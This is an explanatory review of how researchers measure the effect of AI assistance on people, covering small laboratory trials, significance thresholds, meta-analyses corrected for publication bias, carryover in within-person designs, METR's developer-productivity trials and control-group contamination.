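*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. Five, chosen at random, used the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five used the internet alone. Each person had about three days to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed every stage on their first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

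The first-attempt difference is large but very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse with ChatGPT to 73 points better. If ChatGPT made no difference, about half of such studies would show a gap at least this large. Even if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study would need about 23 people per group to detect the increase with 80% power, or 39 at the 0.5% significance level.

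Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for such studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. Instead, they want researchers to record in detail what happens at each step, including the mistakes people make and how they use the AI. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a success rate alone would not have revealed.

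*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite view and calls for P values below 0.005 before researchers make a new causal claim about AI. The reasoning is that early studies set precedents in a young field, where researchers can choose among many analyses and the results may affect whether a company releases a system. It would accept weaker evidence for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also prefers labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" to a division between significant and nonsignificant.

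This threshold would rule out any claim of a novel effect from the Los Alamos study. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the P value would have been about 0.008.

The stricter threshold is most useful for surprising claims, because they are less likely to be true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims with 80% power, and 100 of them are true. At the 5% level, they would get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of their findings would be wrong. At the 0.5% level, about 5% of their findings would be wrong. But if 500 of the claims were true, only about 6% of the findings would be wrong even at the 5% level. The stricter threshold therefore matters less for the claim that a good chatbot helps people with a task it does well, since it is usually less certain how large that benefit is than whether it exists.

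A stricter significance threshold also makes significant estimates more exaggerated unless the sample grows. With 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.2, an estimate would have to be at least 3.6 times the true effect to be significant at the 0.5% level.

The argument against hypothesis testing has weaknesses too. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and researchers usually handle such differences with random assignment and a standard error. Paskov and colleagues report that decision-makers increasingly use these studies in deciding whether to deploy AI systems, which weakens Romero-Severson and colleagues' claim that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. A developer may want to say that its model doesn't help novices do something dangerous, and a detailed description of ten people can't establish that.

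Studies that use rich description can also be large. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that larger studies are better, and suggest a rule of thumb based on persistence. If someone has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after a failure, the group using AI should have about 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of producing no such success. The group would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of at least one.

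Caine defends small samples more moderately, arguing that no sample is "too small" without qualification, because each additional person adds some information and no sample size suddenly makes a study valid. Caine also found that many quantitative CHI studies lacked the power to detect even large effects, and recommended replicating small studies in particular. Both points seem right, since a study of ten people has some value but can't support every claim that a study of a thousand could.

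Five people are enough to reveal common problems. If a misleading instruction trips up 40% of novices, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will run into it. For a problem that affects 10%, the chance is 41%. One unaided success also proves that a novice can do the task. At Los Alamos, experts offered help to people who got stuck, so the successes there are weaker evidence of what novices could do alone. A small study can't give a useful estimate of the average benefit or show that there is none.

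A larger randomized study can answer those questions for its participants and tasks, but it may not explain why the AI helped. Researchers can combine the two approaches by first watching a few people closely to find out where the AI helps or misleads them, then measuring those steps in a larger experiment. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that several people who run biology studies gave similar advice, recommending that researchers test and revise the task on a small scale before recruiting many participants.

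Testing each specialist both with and without AI can also reduce the number of specialists a study needs, to about a quarter if people's two scores correlate at 0.5. But carryover makes this design a poor fit for laboratory procedures, because people who learn a procedure with AI can't unlearn it before trying again without AI.

Researchers can also run a small study more than once. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) reports two runs with small classes and bases its conclusions only on trends that appeared in both. This gives some protection against chance results, but if the AI had no effect, two runs would still point in the same direction about half the time. Combining the data from both runs would usually be more informative. The study also had no control group, so any improvement might have come from practice, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't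 have ruled that out.

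## What do the pooled studies show once publication bias is allowed for?

A small experiment that finds a benefit tends to exaggerate it, so researchers often combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. They convert every result to one scale, usually Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), and take a weighted average. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it can't make up for studies that were never published. If experiments in which AI helped are easier to publish than those in which it made no difference, the average will be too high, however many published experiments it includes.

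### How researchers pool results and look for missing ones

Suppose a team pools the invented chatbot study of 60 people, which found an effect of 0.5, with a study of 1,000 people that found 0.2. The simplest method weights each result by one over its squared standard error. The large study then counts about 17 times as much as the small one, and the weighted average is 0.22.

That method assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect. For most purposes, *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026) recommends a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from study to study. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the large study counts only about 1.4 times as much as the small one, and the average rises to 0.33. So when effects differ a lot, a random-effects average gives little protection against exaggerated results from small studies.

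The confidence interval around the average shows how precisely researchers have estimated it. Someone choosing a tool needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably lie. With hundreds of studies, an average of 0.5 might have a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.55. But if true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the prediction interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes tools that do harm. Many papers report only I², the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. Brini and Leung point out that an I² of 90% doesn't show whether the effects range from large to very large or from helpful to harmful.

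To look for missing studies, researchers draw a funnel plot, with each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical one. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom. If small studies with disappointing results never appeared in print, one bottom corner will be empty. Egger's test checks for this by fitting a line:

effect = a + b × standard error

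If b is clearly above zero, less precise studies report larger effects. Another method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side of the funnel plot, fills the gap with invented studies that mirror those on the other side, and recalculates the average.

*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) cautions that a lopsided funnel is not definitive evidence of publication bias. Small studies may show larger effects because they are less rigorous, or because their researchers supervise participants more closely and the tool really does work better. Part of the pattern can also be arithmetic, since standardized effects are mechanically correlated with their standard errors, as Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) note in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*. With 30 people per group, the standard error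 is about 0.26 for an effect of 0.5 and 0.29 for an effect of 1.5, so the larger result looks slightly less precise even though the samples are the same size.

### Augmentation without synergy

In the broadest meta-analysis of AI assistance, from October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and found that crowdworkers gained less than other participants. They separate augmentation, where people with AI beat people alone, from synergy, where people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone.

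They found augmentation, with an average g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. They did not find synergy. In the 54 experiments (171 effect sizes) that also tested the AI by itself, the combination scored 0.35 lower (interval 0.18 to 0.52) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI can still help people when the combination falls short in this way. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, people did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still.

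The synergy test is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 30 people or runs, the higher average would be too high by about 0.1 standard deviations by chance. That could explain only part of the 0.35 gap. Leaving out eight outlying experiments has a larger effect, shrinking the gap to 0.20, but the gap remains significant.

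The two results also differ in how far publication bias could explain them. For synergy, Egger's test showed no significant asymmetry (P = 0.098), and a preference for publishing successes would make the human-AI combination look better, not worse. For augmentation, gains were larger in smaller experiments (P < 0.001), but trim-and-fill estimated that no experiments were missing, so the average stayed at 0.53.

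Both results can be correct because the two methods test for different patterns. Suppose three large experiments find effects of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4, and three small ones find 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The smaller experiments have larger effects, which is the pattern Egger's test checks for. But when true effects vary this much, the model weights the experiments almost equally and puts the average near 0.5, with three results on each side at matching distances. Trim-and-fill compares how many results lie far from the average on each side, regardless of study size, so it adds no results. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that their trim-and-fill result is inconclusive. The true average is probably somewhat below 0.53, but neither test shows by how much.

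Effects also vary widely between experiments, with an I² of 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. We can estimate a rough prediction interval for augmentation from the paper's figures, since the average has a standard error of about 0.04 and comes from 451 experiments. If the model weights the experiments about equally, their results must have a standard deviation of about 0.04 × √451, or 0.85. Little of that variation is due to chance, so the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 2.

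AI agents did nearly all of the review. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 titles and abstracts and passed 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then read those papers, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked a random 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is encouraging, but if 5% of papers contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in five. The researchers checked another 30 papers per stage themselves and call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

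The earlier analysis gives some reassurance about the new figures because humans carried it out. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. They found augmentation of 0.64 and a shortfall in synergy of 0.23, close to the new figures, from almost entirely different papers. The agreement is weaker evidence against publication bias, because the 2024 augmentation results also had an asymmetric funnel plot, and selective publication of positive results would inflate both averages. The team chose not to correct the 2024 figure because, they said, many correction methods overcorrect.

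The 2024 analysis also suggests that synergy depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people beat the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI beat people. Such losses should become more common as models improve, and researchers will miss them if they never test the AI alone.

### Programming: faster in the laboratory

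Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* and found a smaller benefit. Their review covers 23 studies of programmers and programming students, published up to 2025. AI assistance raised productivity by 0.33 on average (interval 0.09 to 0.58), based on 16 effects from 14 studies. The reported variation between studies implies a prediction interval of about −0.7 to 1.4. If true effects follow a bell curve, AI would slow programmers down in roughly a quarter of settings.

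Much of the variation was associated with where the study took place. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that short, well-defined laboratory tasks make AI look more useful than it is in everyday development. That is plausible, but the measures also differed. All seven laboratory studies timed people on a task, while five of the seven field studies counted output, such as lines of code or commits (saved changes to a project). A programmer who finishes a task sooner doesn't necessarily make more commits.

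As in the larger analysis, the funnel plot for productivity was strongly lopsided, but trim-and-fill detected no missing studies. Maier and colleagues infer that the asymmetry does not come from suppressed null results, but trim-and-fill cannot establish that. The difference between settings gives them a better argument. If laboratory experiments tend to be small and also have larger true effects, the funnel would be lopsided even if researchers had published every result.

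Study quality is another reason for caution. The benefit averaged 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk. The difference could be chance (P = 0.089), but its direction is consistent with flawed designs exaggerating the benefit.

The average effect on learning was 0.14 (interval −0.18 to 0.47), from ten studies with 1,069 students, and the funnel plot looked symmetrical. But this average combines two very different results. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the control group when they could use it in the final exam, and 0.06 lower when they couldn't. Only the second result measures what they had learned, because the first mostly measures how well they program with AI's help.

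### Learning: what remains after correction

There are far more meta-analyses in education than in programming. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš et al., 2026) combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 of them and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After correction, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected figure, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.323.

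One way to correct for publication bias is to use a selection model, which estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a nonsignificant one. Suppose 20 published studies are significant, with an average effect of 0.6, and 10 are nonsignificant, with an average effect of 0.1. The plain average is 0.43. If the pattern of P values suggests that only one in five nonsignificant studies was published, each of those 10 is counted five times, and the average falls to 0.24. The corrected average depends on how the model assumes selection works, so Bartoš and colleagues averaged over several models.

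Their prediction interval runs from −1.52 to 1.91. If that range is accurate and true effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten applications of AI would harm learning. But an effect of −1.5 would move an average student down to about the seventh percentile, which is hard to believe of a chatbot or a tutoring program. Some of the spread probably comes from errors in the studies or in the meta-analyses that collected them. The interval is better evidence that we can't use these studies to predict a given tool's effect than that AI often does this much harm. Bartoš and colleagues found no type of use with consistent benefits, and studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results.

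*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a more selective review, reports more favourable results. It is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, which the team updates every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and puts the average effect at 0.52 (interval 0.32 to 0.72). The team found no evidence of publication bias, using a method that Bartoš helped to develop. They also asked authors about studies with implausible data or nonexistent references, and excluded those whose authors didn't reply.

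This careful vetting may explain part of the difference from the broader analysis, as may the restriction to mathematics. But 37 studies give a bias test much less data than 1,840 effects do, and 17 of the 37 didn't assign students at random. The average effect was 0.35 in the 12 that randomized individual students. The overall average also combines very different uses of AI. The average was 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested replacement. The reported variation implies a prediction interval of about −0.6 to 1.7 for a single outcome in a new study. The result gives mathematics teachers some reason for optimism about adding AI to existing lessons, but it doesn't support a general claim that AI improves learning.

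### The retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis

The best-known meta-analysis in this field no longer stands. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published it in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, pooling 51 studies. They reported that ChatGPT had a large effect on students' learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate effects on their perception of learning (0.456) and higher-order thinking (0.457). An effect of 0.867 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81% of the control group. Wang and Fan suggested that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education.

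The paper spread quickly. GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026) reports 492,000 accesses, and Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports more than 500 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals.

Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they allowed for publication bias, all three effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. This is unsurprising because many of the studies were small. According to GovTech, 33 of the 51 had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each of two groups, only an estimate of about 0.47 or more is significant, so if journals mostly print significant results, small studies will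 produce a large average whatever the true effect.

Another team objected to the data themselves. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists data extraction errors, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The team asked the editors to consider retraction after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan resolved nothing. If the team is right about the extraction, the reanalysis is unreliable too, because a correction for publication bias starts from the same extracted numbers. We could then still conclude that Wang and Fan's paper gave no good evidence of a benefit, but not that the benefit is zero.

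The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, eleven months after it appeared. In the retraction notice, the editor cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and wrote that these undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's inquiries, according to Computing. GovTech reports that the notice cites no specific discrepancies, so readers can't tell whether the extraction errors, the statistical objections or something else persuaded the editor. The retraction removes one source of support for the claim that ChatGPT helps students, along with any support later papers gained by citing it, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help.

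Other reviews in the field have similar weaknesses. Strohmaier and colleagues cite an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious problems in every one.

### What pooling cannot repair

Corrections for publication bias adjust for missing studies, but they assume that the published ones measured the right thing and made fair comparisons. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post on the blog Code Acts in Education, the education researcher Ben Williamson describes a check by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues of the studies behind two ChatGPT meta-analyses, including the retracted one. They found that most of those studies did not give the ChatGPT group and the control group comparable teaching. Pooling many studies with this flaw would give a precise estimate, but it would not isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

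Standardized effects also make different outcomes look interchangeable. Half a standard deviation might mean a few minutes saved on an email or several more correct diagnoses in a hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their method doesn't make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions. The weights can also mislead. Some experiments in their 2024 analysis judged accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15, but the model weighted them only by the variation between participants. An experiment with many people and 15 images would count as precise, even though another 15 images might have given a different result.

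Pooling also cannot bring old experiments up to date. In the programming meta-analysis, the underlying model is named for 11 of the 16 productivity effects, and nine of those 11 used GPT-3.5 or an earlier OpenAI model. The assistants in most of the programming studies are several generations older than the AI agents that carried out Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Maier and colleagues observe that the average gain stayed flat as newer studies came in, and suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity. The flat average is weak evidence for this because the sample includes so few recent models. A living meta-analysis can add new experiments within weeks of publication, but it still lags behind new models because the experiments have to be run first, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept only peer-reviewed papers.

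## How does participants' experience with AI change the result?

An AI system's effect on people can change as they use it. Within an hour they get used to a task and then grow tired of it. Over weeks they may become skilled with the tool, or lose some of their ability to work without it. Some come to depend on it so much that they refuse to join any study that would make them do without it.

### Order effects within one session

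In a within-participant design, anything that makes people's second block of work different from their first can look like an effect of the AI. Practice raises later scores and fatigue lowers them. Researchers usually handle both by counterbalancing, where a random half of the participants start with the AI and the rest start without it.

Suppose the invented chatbot study gives each of its sixty people two sets of ten questions, one with the chatbot and one without. On whichever set comes first, people average 5.5 right answers alone and 6.5 with the chatbot, so the true benefit is one question. Practice adds 0.6 to whichever set comes second. People who get the chatbot second then seem to gain 1.6 questions, and people who get it first seem to gain 0.4. The average of these two gains is 1, which matches the true benefit.

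Counterbalancing fails when the carryover effect depends on which condition came first. Suppose the chatbot shows people how to break a question into parts, and those who use it first then get 0.8 more questions right when they work alone.

| Order | Alone | With chatbot | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only: chatbot second | 5.5 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Practice only: chatbot first | 6.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
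| With carryover: chatbot second | 5.5 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| With carryover: chatbot first | 6.9 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

With carryover, the estimated average benefit falls to 0.6 questions, so the chatbot looks less useful because people learned from it. The error is half the size of the carryover, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. Carryover can also inflate the estimate. If starting with the chatbot made people careless and lowered their later scores by 0.8 questions, the estimate would be 1.4.

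Fatigue can also depend on which tasks come first. If unaided work is more tiring, people who start with it are more tired when they switch than people who start with the AI, which makes the AI look less helpful than it is.

A team can check for unequal carryover by adding each person's two scores and comparing the average totals for the two orders. In the example, these are 12.6 and 13.4. But the check compares two separate groups of thirty, and if a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, it would detect this difference only about 15% of the time. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that carryover was equal.

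Comparing only the first sets is fair, because participants haven't done any other set yet. However, it doubles the standard error from 0.26 to 0.52 and leaves the team with the original study's 48% power. It is better to consider carryover before choosing the design. Testing each person with and without the AI makes sense when the AI supplies something they can't reuse, such as a fact about one case. Separate groups are safer when the AI demonstrates a method.

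### Learning over weeks

In single-session studies, participants are often new to the tool. They may try it on everything out of curiosity, or waste time on questions it answers badly. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little benefit for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI.

Researchers can select people who already use AI well, train everyone beforehand, or balance the groups by experience. These designs measure different things. Another interviewee complained that studies often mix up how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A company planning next month's rollout needs to know about current use, while someone assessing a model's long-term risks needs to know about later use.

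To see what people learn, researchers have to measure them more than once, including at least once without the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, students practiced with the help assigned to their class and then took an exam without it. One group practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a control group with only books and notes.

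During practice, students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exams, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while the hint group scored about the same as the control group. If the study had ended after practice, both versions would have appeared to help a lot. The exams came straight after practice, so they measured how much students learned that day rather than how months of AI use affect their mathematics.

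In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained most. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. During outages, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

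The two results are compatible. A student can copy a solution without understanding it, whereas a support agent still has to read the customer's messages and decide whether the suggested reply fits. This could explain why the results differ, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

The customer-support study compared agents who had received the tool with agents still waiting for it, so it also avoided asking anyone to give up a tool they already had. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such phased rollouts underused, since companies often introduce a product in stages anyway. But managers may choose who goes first, and if they start with their most enthusiastic teams, the comparison is no longer fair.

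### METR's first trial: slower, but it felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomized trials with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers earned $150 an hour working on their own open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

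Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% time saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

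The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' predictions. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + c × log(predicted time without AI)

where "AI allowed" is 1 or 0. Logarithms turn percentage changes into additions, so a single b can describe the effect on short and long tasks alike. The value of b that corresponds to a 19% increase is about 0.17. Since the developers made their predictions before the coin flip, adjusting for them can't introduce a bias.

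The 19% slowdown is well known but uncertain. The published confidence interval treats tasks as the unit of analysis, although only 16 developers took part. That interval only just excludes zero, and the team got a somewhat wider one when they resampled developers first and then tasks within each developer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79% and finds the data compatible with large speedups as well as large slowdowns.

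Becker and colleagues found few signs that the developers were still learning to use Cursor, although only 44% had used it before. Leaving out as many as the first eight AI tasks from each developer made little difference to the result, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

One developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that AI helps after long practice. After publication, a second developer reported having miscounted their hours and having had over 100 before the trial began. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced Cursor users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users might show a speedup partly because their unaided skills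 had faded.

Task order could also have biased the trial. Developers received their tasks in batches and chose which to do first. If they did the no-AI tasks while fresh and the AI tasks in the evening, AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't see enough of the developers' working days to rule it out.

Other evidence suggests that the slowdown had more to do with the work than with the participants' inexperience. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks checking and cleaning up its output. They also seemed to lose more time on tasks they already knew well. These reasons apply much less to beginners or small new projects, and the paper explicitly doesn't extend its result to most programmers.

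### METR's second trial and the people who stayed away

After the first trial, one participant said they probably wouldn't join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their work. This comment foreshadowed a problem with the next trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on this larger trial, which began in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

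This time the results suggested a benefit from AI. Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that the returning developers gained more because they had more practice with AI.

The results from the ten returning developers don't isolate the effect of experience, because the models, the pay and the choice of tasks had also changed. If those ten were typical of the original 16, the effect of AI on task time went from 19% longer to 18% shorter, a relative drop of about 31%, with a rough interval of 5% to 50%. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

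The main problem was selection, both of developers and of tasks. More developers now declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Random assignment can't fix this because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

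METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it thinks higher expectations of AI explain more of the refusals than the lower pay does. That may be right, but the trial can't separate their effects because expectations and pay changed at the same time.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose three tasks would take 1, 2 and 6 hours by hand and half as long with AI. If developers abandon the six-hour task when they can't use AI, the average time without AI falls from 3 hours to 1.5. The average with AI is also 1.5 hours, so a tool that halves the time seems to have no effect. METR's adjustment for predicted difficulty would remove some of this bias, but not the part that comes from tasks that turned out harder than predicted.

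Measuring time had also become harder, because developers increasingly did other things while AI agents worked on their own. If a developer supervises two tasks for an hour and records an hour for each, AI looks half as fast as it is.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This assumes that AI really does help a lot on the missing tasks. The first trial is a reason for caution, because its developers expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data to test whether AI saved more time where developers expected it to. AI cut task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

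So expectations seem to contain some information, although TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference. If half of all tasks were missing and AI saved 12% on each, the true average saving would be about 9%. With more generous assumptions about both tasks and developers, TFD gets 20%. The missing tasks could be far more extreme than any that developers submitted, like the one that AI would cut from 20 hours to two, and no reanalysis can recover them. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown.

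### What METR has tried instead

METR lists several ways to continue. Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade people to work without AI for a while. Giving every developer the same fixed task prevents them from withholding tasks but makes the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also reduce withholding. But it needs more participants, and more developers would refuse because the control group would lose AI altogether.

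The other options are questionnaires, records of how developers use AI in their ordinary work, and tests of what AI agents can do alone. None of these includes the randomized comparison. METR has since published widely varying results from some of these approaches.

A week before the post about the second trial, METR (2026) published an estimate of time savings based on 5,305 transcripts of work with the coding agent Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The author calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

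One reason is that people do different work when AI makes it faster. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with an AI agent on an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. The agent makes the task ten times faster. But if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart, and it is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the value of that hour has only doubled. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, by METR, separates gains on people's old tasks, gains on their new tasks and gains in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

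METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt a figure that large. The developers in the first trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working at 0.84 times their usual speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The same error in the survey would turn 1.4 to 2 into roughly 0.9 to 1.3. That correction is crude, since value isn't speed and the tools had improved, but it shows that a self-reported gain of this size is weak evidence of a real one.

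The newest attempt, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot published in November. It returns to random assignment, with each participant given one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR counts as a speedup of 1.8 times.

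Participants have no reason to refuse because everybody gets an AI, and they can't withhold the task because it is fixed. However, the design measures how much better people do with one model than with another, so it can't answer the original question of how much either model helps compared with no AI. The study also used a single task, speeding up a script, which may suit a newer model unusually well because people can make progress by trying many changes.

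### When the control group uses AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI don't always do so. A simple formula gives the effect on the result:

observed difference = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose AI raises the success rate of anyone who uses it by 10 percentage points. In the AI group 90% of people use it, and in the control group 35% secretly use it. The AI group's success rate then rises by 9 points and the control group's by 3.5, so the measured difference is 5.5 points.

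Detecting the smaller difference takes (10/5.5)², or about 3.3, times as many people, so a study planned for 126 would need about 417. On a platform where only 5% of the control group secretly used AI, the difference would be 8.5 points and the study would need about 40% more people than planned.

If researchers know both shares, they can estimate the true effect by dividing the observed difference by the gap between the shares. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the study still needs the extra participants. The correction also assumes that secret users gain as much from AI as everyone else, which is doubtful if people cheat mainly on the questions where AI helps most.

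The formula can be applied to METR's first trial, where the team checked screen recordings. Developers prompted an AI model in about 84% of the recordings where AI was allowed, and used AI in 3 of the 54 where it wasn't. The gap is about 78 percentage points, so the slowdown caused by using AI would be about 24% instead of 19%. Contamination of this kind shrinks an effect towards zero but doesn't reverse it, so cheating can't explain why developers were slower when AI was allowed.

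Dropping the people who broke the rules can distort the result more than keeping them. Suppose six of the 30 people in the invented control group open a chatbot because they find the questions hard. They would have averaged 4 right answers alone, and they get 5 with the chatbot. If the researchers keep them, the measured benefit is 0.8 questions instead of 1. If the researchers drop them, the remaining 24 average about 5.9, and the measured benefit falls to about 0.6. It is better to find out who used AI, keep everyone in the main analysis and use the formula as a check.

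Participants have to be honest about whether they used AI. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Others preferred to prevent AI use with restricted laptops or a network that blocks AI sites. Several thought that rewarding people for following the rules works better than catching those who break them.

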